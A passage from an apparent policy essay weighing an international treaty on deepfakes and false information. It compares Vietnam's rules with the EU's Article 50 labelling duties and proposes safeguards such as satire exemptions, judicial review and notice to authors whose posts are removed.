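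Vietnam borrowed labelling duties from the EU but added a security ban and left out the word "satirical", which supports the opponents on one point. However, Vietnam did this without any negotiation, so staying away from negotiations would not have prevented it. A treaty adds risk through shared evidence and political cover. That risk is small for a common file format and reasonably small for offences with an identifiable victim, such as fraud or sexual deepfakes. It is large for any common offence of spreading false information, since the states involved disagree about who may decide what is false. Democracies can join the first two kinds of agreement and refuse the third, provided the file format does not require the author's identity.

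### Safeguards

A narrow definition would do the most to prevent misuse. The Commission's test for a deepfake is a usable model because it requires both close resemblance and a capacity to mislead, judged in context. An international text could also require that the content caused or risked a specific harm to someone, which would exclude most of the posts about landmarks and police uniforms.

A rule with criminal penalties should exempt obvious satire entirely, even when it insults somebody powerful. Article 50 only lets satirists use a less intrusive label, which is sensible for a labelling duty. Guidelines from the European Commission (2026) have a separate section on artistic, satirical and fictional deepfakes.

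Someone other than the offended agency should decide whether content is false. The UN human rights office criticised Vietnam's 2018 cybersecurity law for letting officials censor posts without judicial oversight. A common rule could require a court's approval before one state helps another identify an author. A more modest rule for removals would require telling the author which authority complained and why. Meta says it does this in most cases where a government or court asked for the restriction, although the critic in Asia Times says he heard nothing.

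The 88 Project, a human-rights group, has urged companies to refuse orders issued under Vietnam's 2024 decree on internet services if they violate free expression, and has urged the United States and the UN to press for the decree's repeal. A company that refuses every order might lose its Vietnamese users, who would then have fewer places to read criticism of any kind. Companies can refuse selectively, though, as Meta did when it left 77 pages up. ITIF's *Vietnam's Content Moderation Regulation* (2025) argues that the rules impose costs on American companies, which gives Washington a commercial reason to raise the subject too. But a trade deal that made compliance cheaper for the platforms would satisfy them without protecting anyone who posts.
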